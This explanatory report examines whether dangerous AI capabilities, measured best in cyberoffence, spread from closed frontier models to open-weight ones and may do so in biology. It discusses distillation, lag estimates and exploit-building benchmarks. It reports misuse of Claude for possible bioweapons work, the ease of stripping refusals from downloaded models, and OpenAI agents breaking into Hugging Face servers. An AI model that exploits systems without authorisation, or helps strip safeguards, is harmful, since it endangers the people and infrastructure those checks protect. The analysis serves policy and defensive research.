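# Whether dangerous AI capabilities that spread in one domain will spread in others

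## How a dangerous AI skill reaches cheap and free models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities are *misuse capabilities*, meaning they would materially help someone who intends harm. A *domain* is a field of possible misuse, such as cyberoffence (breaking into computer systems), biology (above all, help with biological weapons) or persuasion. In cyberoffence, abilities first found only in the strongest commercial models have appeared within months in models that anyone can download. Whether the same will happen in other domains depends partly on how skills move between models.

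A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. Most frontier models are *closed*, meaning users can reach them only through a service run by the developer or a host. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, which are the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and then run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, through services that let customers adjust a model without getting its weights, to releases that include the training data and code. Most public releases include the weights but not the training data and code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them.

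The difference matters because of *safeguards*, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and closing accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to monitor or ban.

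*Uplift* measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine. A model that answers every question about a dangerous subject gives no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. *Lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Four events

In this report, *spread* means only that a cheap or open-weight model comes to match a frontier model's dangerous skill. Talk of dangerous AI "getting out" tends to combine this with three other events: the frontier model gaining the skill, people who intend harm using it, and harm resulting.

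Each of these events can happen without the others. The accounts that Anthropic banned were using a closed model, so the apparent misuse didn't involve any spread. An open-weight model may also match a frontier model for months without anyone malicious using it, or those who do may fail because they lack money, patience or a laboratory. Test scores can show that a model has a skill, but showing that criminals use it requires account records or police work, and a model running on a private machine leaves no records with any company. A chart of open-weight models closing in on closed ones is therefore evidence of spread, but a forecast of attacks also needs evidence that malicious people will use the models and succeed.

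### The routes of spread

The most direct route is for a developer to publish a model's weights. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023, and OpenAI did it in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019. Many of the strongest releases now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Anyone who downloads the weights gets everything the model can do, including dangerous skills, unless the developer kept the model from learning them by removing dangerous material from its training text.

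In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had earlier turned to open-weight models when OpenAI agents broke into its servers, because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack, CBS News reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not accept that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

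Theft would also put a closed model's weights in the hands of people with no company reputation to protect. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

Skills also spread, more slowly, as prices fall. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, records that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, sees this as the usual pattern. His *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) describes how costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A cheap closed model also spreads a skill, but its developer can still monitor use and refuse requests.

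Small models also catch up with large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. This may matter more for misuse than price does, because people who run a model on a home computer don't need a hosting company, which might notice what they are doing.

Better training methods and cheaper hardware drive both trends. Training a program to recognise images at 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have also become more efficient to train. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) with little more than a quarter of the computation OpenAI used for the original GPT-4 (March 2023), yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's index of overall ability.

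### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

It would be natural to conclude that cheaper training lets everyone else catch up with the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why this need not follow. Write *i* for the money a developer spends on computing. Hardware prices turn that money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and the training method turns the operations into performance, so that

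*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time. The *access effect* is that the money needed to reach a given performance *p* falls, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment *i* buys better performance for every developer, including the richest. In the paper's illustration, the biggest spender reaches capability X first, a mid-sized company later, and an individual later still. By the time the individual reaches X, the biggest spender is well past it.

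For misuse, the access effect is the greater concern. A person who wants a model to write working malware needs one good enough for that job, even if better models exist elsewhere. The performance effect gives defenders a chance, because leading developers are likely to encounter a dangerous skill first and still have stronger models when others reach it. The period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is called the *adaptation time*. Pilz and colleagues suggested using it, for example, to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

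They also saw two ways this could fail. Where extra performance stops being useful, the followers catch up with the leaders. And in some domains a better model may not help the defender much. Their example is biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker predictor.

In the basic model, each actor has only the AI models it can train itself. This simplification matters a good deal in 2026. A follower can avoid the whole cost of training by using published weights, as the three researchers pointed out, or part of it through distillation.

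### Distillation

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model produces answers or worked solutions, and developers train a weaker "student" model on them. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Distillation appeals to developers because they pay for a hard answer once and can train on it many times. But the student does not learn everything the teacher can do, and training it still takes a lot of computing power.

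In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models through millions of requests, using intermediaries to hide where the requests came from. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Anthropic has separately accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting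 over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. In talks that July, Chinese officials had said that distillation is a standard method of AI development and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The two governments largely agree about the method itself. The American agencies acknowledge that distillation is legitimate and useful, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, praised it in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) while condemning large-scale covert copying. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

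Distillation's contribution to the spread is harder to measure. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks constant distillation is probably a large part of how open models keep up, but expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback on the results. The volume of requests proves that the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much the answers improved their models.

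It is also not obvious that distillation transfers dangerous capabilities. The agencies list only commercial skills, such as reasoning, coding, customer service and legal work. A teacher model that refuses questions about pathogens gives the student model few answers about them to copy, so the student would more plausibly gain a dangerous skill indirectly, by becoming better at reasoning in general.

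### How long the lag is

The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on the index.

The size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Measured as the wait for a match to GPT-5, the lag is eight and a half months. But on these scores, Kimi K2.6 would still have been at the frontier until Gemini 3 Pro came out, and measured from that date the lag is five months.

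Epoch AI measures the shorter kind. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available, finds the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better, and counts the days in between. It then averages these counts over the whole period. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and if the open-weight model must simply have the higher score, the average for 2026 rises from four months to six.

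The choice of tests matters even more. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open-weight model did the same. Open-weight models ran 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Most likely, developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of the training data, which inflates their scores. Some of the difference may come from flaws in the private testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose versions can perform slightly worse, and a few of the "private" tests were not fully private from the closed developers. Still, Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and Lambert, who is enthusiastic about open models,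 puts the gap at about six months and expects six to nine. The longer figures look like the better guide for a skill that has to work outside a test.

In the same analysis, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterward. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation is rapidly closing the gap, although the gap might have grown faster without distillation.

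These lag estimates are averages over general ability, and the lag in a single domain can differ. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyberoffence. The estimates also count only from a model's first public score. Leading companies do not always release their best models, so a dangerous skill may exist inside a laboratory for some time before then. If the company warns others, defenders gain that time as well.

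### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

When the developer of a closed model finds that it has a dangerous skill, the developer can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it, and every user gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. But copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain available. Anyone with a copy can also train it to stop refusing requests, which takes far less effort than building a model.

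Some policymakers therefore judge each release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open-weight model only slightly more capable than the last one passes that test easily, and so does its successor. Since no release can be undone, the small additions add up, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the total risk can become substantial even if each release looked acceptable.

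## The argument from one domain to the next

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, usually to break into a system.) The company expected many other models to gain the same skill because AI was improving so quickly. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models had arrived, with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 as its example.

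The forecast about hacking came true, and many people now make a similar one about other domains, above all biology. Written out in full, their reasoning has four premises:

1. In at least one domain, a misuse capability has spread.
2. The causes of that spread were general: rising general ability, falling costs, distillation, and developers' incentive to release their models. (*General ability* is the common factor that makes a model's scores on many different tests rise together.)
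3. The dangerous skill in the second domain depends on the same causes.
4. Nobody will hold the skill back in the second domain more effectively than in the first.

Therefore the skill will probably spread in the second domain too.

This conclusion is about whether dangerous capabilities spread, not whether they lead to harm. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path to a biological attack. She could be right even if all four premises are true.

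### What would defeat each premise

The claim that a misuse capability has already spread has the most direct support. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. To refute this premise, a critic would have to show that the tests overstate the ability of open-weight models relative to closed ones. The lack of active defenders in the institute's simulated networks doesn't show this, because it made the tests easier for closed models too. If anything, the institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

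The second premise, that the causes were general, is more open to doubt. It would be false if open-weight models became good at hacking mainly because their developers trained them for it, and there is some evidence that they did. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The previous version, GLM-5.2, was already closer to closed models in hacking than in overall ability. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the June 2026 model matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, which are lags of about six and four months.

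If general ability were the only cause, the two lags should be about equal. The two-month difference is weak evidence of another cause, because it is small and the two closed models come from different companies. But special training matters for the forecast, because developers will repeat it only where they have a reason to. Many companies would pay for a model that finds flaws in their own software. Hardly any would pay for one that makes viruses more dangerous, but plenty would pay for one that is good at virology, so the main question is how much of the dangerous skill comes with general skill at virology.

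The third premise, that the new skill has the same causes, would fail for a skill that stayed poor while models improved at everything else. Some skills might lag because feedback on them is slow. A model practising hacking on a simulated network can be told at once whether it has broken in, but a laboratory procedure it proposes can't be tested until somebody carries it out. A skill might also lag because it depends on data that few developers have. Either obstacle could be temporary, and test scores can show whether a given skill is lagging.

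Critics dispute the fourth premise, that nobody will hold the skill back more effectively. The programmer antirez believes that developers can leave certain branches of science out of an open-weight model's training text and still have a useful model. Leaving out hacking would be much harder because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Dario Amodei, in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, says that China has its own interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, so limited cooperation on them may be possible.

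There is also a political argument that the spread of hacking skill makes the spread of later skills less likely. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will do little to prepare for a threat and then overreact once it causes damage. It expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking that does billions of dollars in damage, and governments to respond by banning open weights. The post also expects some warning before AI makes bioterrorism far deadlier. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent (the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero), and AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. It concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points.

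Another weakness of this argument is that a ban would have to come before the release of the first open-weight model with the dangerous skill, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Developers are also under pressure to publish. The companies that signed the July letter reported by CBS News accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but still opposed prohibition. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very capable at exploiting security flaws. It responded by delaying the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, Axios reports.

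If one of the premises is false, the argument fails, but the skill may still spread for another reason. For example, antirez thinks the real risk is that someone inside a frontier company leaks a model.

### Three versions of the argument

People who reason from hacking to other domains do so in three ways, and they often slide between them.

The simplest argument is that because one dangerous skill has spread, the next one will too. An AI safety expert appealed to this precedent when warning of "a ‘Mythos’ moment for AI and Bio", a remark that Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quoted from the Financial Times. But one precedent is a very small sample. The UK institute wrote that because it had tested only hacking, "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its results.

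The institute was just as careful about predictions within hacking. It said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in closed models' abilities, which came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A few months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. So the institute's caution reflects the limits of its tests and is not a forecast that other skills won't spread.

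A direct test in a domain is better evidence than an inference from general ability. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on policy, says that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months on average, and then turns to what this means for biological attacks. The three-month lag measures general ability, and the post gives no lag for biology. It gives separate reasons for concern, such as how easily users can strip a model of its refusals, but these are about safeguards rather than skill. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risk and judged their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models.

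Inference from a common cause is stronger, because it gives a reason why the second domain should resemble the first. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that advanced hacking skill emerged when developers trained models as software engineers. The leading companies now want models that do biological research, so they expect that skill at designing biological weapons will probably emerge in the same way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* draws a similar conclusion from a chart comparing models' cyber and biological abilities, which it says "suggests that the same story will unfold in biology". SecureBio, which builds tests of biological risk, also combines several of them into an index, and scores on it have clearly risen from one generation of models to the next.

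Both of these mainly predict that a frontier model will gain a dangerous biological skill, which doesn't by itself show that the skill will spread. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the argument for spread in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, using what Pilz and colleagues called the access effect, the falling cost of a fixed level of capability. People who want to attack a power grid or engineer smallpox need only a fixed level of capability, so the falling cost helps them in both domains.

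Together, these points make a reasonable case. General training gives frontier models the skill, and general progress then makes it inexpensive to acquire. The case can also be tested, because it would be wrong about any skill that did not improve with general ability or that developers managed to leave out.

People who hold the last version of the argument prepare as if the skill will spread, without claiming to know that it will. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI systems diffuse becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to also work on reducing the harm that a given amount of diffusion would do. Toner similarly proposes using the time available to adapt, the "adaptation buffer", to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help infrastructure companies improve their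 security. A Lawfare column applies the idea to hacking, arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

The planning version needs much less evidence than the other two. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that preparing would prevent damage worth 20 times its cost if the skill spread. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of spread is above 1 in 20. The case for starting early is stronger when defences take a long time to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks' lead may have been all that software companies needed to patch their products, while vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer, so a government that waits for proof in biology may start too late.

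But the presumption is not evidence that the skill will spread, and it doesn't justify every precaution. Disease monitoring is useful whatever happens to AI, but a ban on open-weight models would sacrifice large benefits, so its supporters need much better evidence. Amodei worries a great deal about biology, yet he still wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether open-weight models increase the risk, rather than an assumption in either direction. Toner argues that trying to prevent spread indefinitely would be both ineffective and invasive, and recommends planning around it for that reason.

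### How much one case should change a forecast

A small calculation shows what counting cases can achieve. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either a common cause drives spread, in which case each domain spreads with probability 0.95, or the domains are independent and each spreads with probability 0.4. Start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Before seeing any cases, the forecast for a given domain is the average:

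0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675.

Now one domain spreads. That was more likely under a common cause, so the probability of a common cause rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.95) / 0.675 = 0.70,

and the forecast for the next domain becomes 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.4, or about 0.79. If a second domain also spreads, the probability of a common cause rises to 0.85 and the forecast to about 0.87.

These look like impressive gains from two observations, but the result depends heavily on where one starts:

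| Starting probability of a common cause | Forecast before any cases | After one case | After two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.515 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.787 | 0.867 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.939 |

After two cases, a person who started out doubting the common cause is still less confident than someone who started out believing in it was before seeing any. Two people who disagree about whether dangerous capabilities will spread in biology as they did in hacking may agree entirely about hacking and differ only in which row of the table they started from.

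The calculation also gives the evidence too much weight. It treats hacking as a domain chosen in advance, but people talk about hacking because dangerous capabilities spread there. Suppose instead that there are five domains and we learn only that capabilities have spread in at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92, if the domains are independent, and practically 1 if they share a common cause. Learning it therefore raises the probability of a common cause only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the forecast for a sixth domain from 0.675 to 0.69. The right update from hacking probably lies between what the two calculations give, since researchers were watching it closely well before capabilities spread there.

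There is a deeper problem, which more cases won't fix. The calculation assumes that a common cause, if there is one, acts on every domain. Suppose instead that what drives spread is something digital skills share, for instance that a model can practise them on a computer. Hacking, voice cloning and the mass production of propaganda could all spread for that reason. After enough of these cases we might be certain that digital skills spread with probability 0.95. But what does that tell us about a skill that depends on laboratory work? If we think it equally likely that this skill does or doesn't share the cause, and give it a 0.4 chance of spreading if it doesn't, the forecast is

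0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675,

which is where we began. A hundred more digital cases would leave it there. Only evidence about the laboratory skill itself can move it, such as whether models' scores on it rise along with their other scores. If that evidence cut the chance of a shared cause to 0.2, the forecast would fall to 0.51, however many digital skills had spread in the meantime.

### Which cases belong together

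This argument, like any forecast based on past cases, depends on which cases the forecaster considers similar. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. A forecaster could group biological weapons with hacking, because a capable AI model might help with both, or with nuclear weapons, because both require rare materials and hands-on skill.

Surveys sometimes group different domains together before anyone has argued for doing so. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, one of which combined cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. That category is sensible for a study of which risks deserve priority. But a single score for malware, bioweapons and autonomous weapons can't show whether they will spread in similar ways, and citing the shared category as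 evidence that they will would be circular.

The AI field has borrowed from computer security before, with mixed results. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker before the public. Critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

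Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that computer security is an unusual field and that its norms may not carry over. They argued that publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have obtained it otherwise, and helps defenders if a good defence exists and they can easily put it in place. Publication helps defenders a great deal in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

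Weaknesses in other fields are much harder to fix. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks. Social habits are also hard to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody wants to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does.

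They were writing about whether to publish knowledge, not about whether skills spread from model to model, so their argument doesn't undermine the four premises. It does bear on the consequences of a skill spreading. They pointed out that the people who gain most from a publication are those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code extends that zone to people with very little expertise, while a publication that demands a large investment in equipment and further know-how helps far fewer people. The same lag can therefore put a skill within reach of many people in one domain and only a few in another.

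The same lag also helps defenders less in some domains than in others. Six months is a long time for a company patching its software, but Amodei expects defence against an engineered pandemic to take years even in the best case, and points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. So even if hacking is a good guide to whether a biological skill will spread, it could make people dangerously overconfident about how well society would cope.

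Nuclear weapons look like a more reassuring precedent. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have one. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University attributes this partly to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, which made controls at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, enforcement took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

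A skill inside an AI model is more like the knowledge of how to build a bomb than like the uranium, since anyone who has the model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, but they mainly limit who can train the largest models. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit the number of clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. To show the difference, Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss some owners.

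So the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect dangerous skills to stay in closed models, but some reason to hope that harm won't follow automatically, provided that the domain has something as necessary and hard to get as uranium is for nuclear weapons. People who work on biology disagree about whether it does. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Guerra stresses how much an attacker would still have to obtain, build and test. RAND's strategy would make the materials harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

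## Cyberoffence, the best measured case of spread

Hacking is the easiest domain in which to check whether a misuse capability has spread. A hacking test usually has a definite result, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't. Several organisations have run such tests on both open-weight and closed models, and most of their estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones.

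### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off the market. Instead, the company set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

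*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack, and to join those parts into a complete attack, than about its ability to find flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on whether Anthropic was exaggerating, as some sceptics thought. It combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which involve building exploits, into one score, the Cyber ECI. According to notes on the article at jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from that April, was two or three months ahead. So the jump was real, though its size was uncertain, and open-weight developers had to make a similar one or fall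 further behind.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but it did not yet match Mythos Preview. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and scores points for how much control its exploit achieves. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

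GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, with the weights due two weeks later. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. The company's own results, which Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* reports, compare it with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model open only to verified organisations:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
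|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Show that a described flaw is real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as it can towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78% |
| ExploitGym (two-hour limit) | Complete exploits | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |

GLM-5.3 improved most on exploit building, the skill that had worried Anthropic. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is three points higher than CAISI's. Subtracting three points from GLM-5.3's score would still leave it only about six points behind Mythos Preview.

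Anthropic ran its own comparison on ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, too few successes to say which is better.

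Anthropic forecast, without giving a date, that the skill would reach many other models. GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months later, but by September the skill still hadn't reached many models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other leading open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the harder test. One model is enough to count as spread, but at that point the spread depended on a single developer.

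### How three organisations measured the lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while eight normally need more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. It kept up with them at every level of difficulty, including the expert tasks.

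AISI also tested models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks with flaws planted in them. The Last Ones, the range it published detailed results for, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

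CAISI, its American counterpart, combined ExploitBench with three other hacking benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model that gains *d* points multiplies its odds of solving a task by

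10^(*d*/400).

On this scale, a 400-point gain raises a model's odds of succeeding at a task from even to ten to one, or a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using different tasks, and the agreement between the two results is better evidence than either alone.

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses the Cyber ECI and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

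| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four hacking benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | September assessment | about 4 months |
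| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarised its results as a lag of four to seven months, but that range describes GLM-5.2 rather than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking when it was released.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, as the two results for GLM-5.2 show. But CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about GLM-5.3, most likely because of the jump in spring 2026.

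GLM-5.3 launched in August, four months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April and six to seven months after Opus 4.6, in January or February. The best closed models improved sharply between those dates, so an open-weight model that only just matched Mythos Preview would have a lag of four months, while one that fell slightly short could have a lag of six. If this explains their different estimates, CAISI and Epoch AI disagree much less about how good GLM-5.3 is than about how many months it lags.

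The same arithmetic makes any single estimate of the lag unreliable. A small difference in test scores can correspond to a lag of several months when closed models improve slowly, and even a large difference may correspond to only a few weeks when they improve suddenly.

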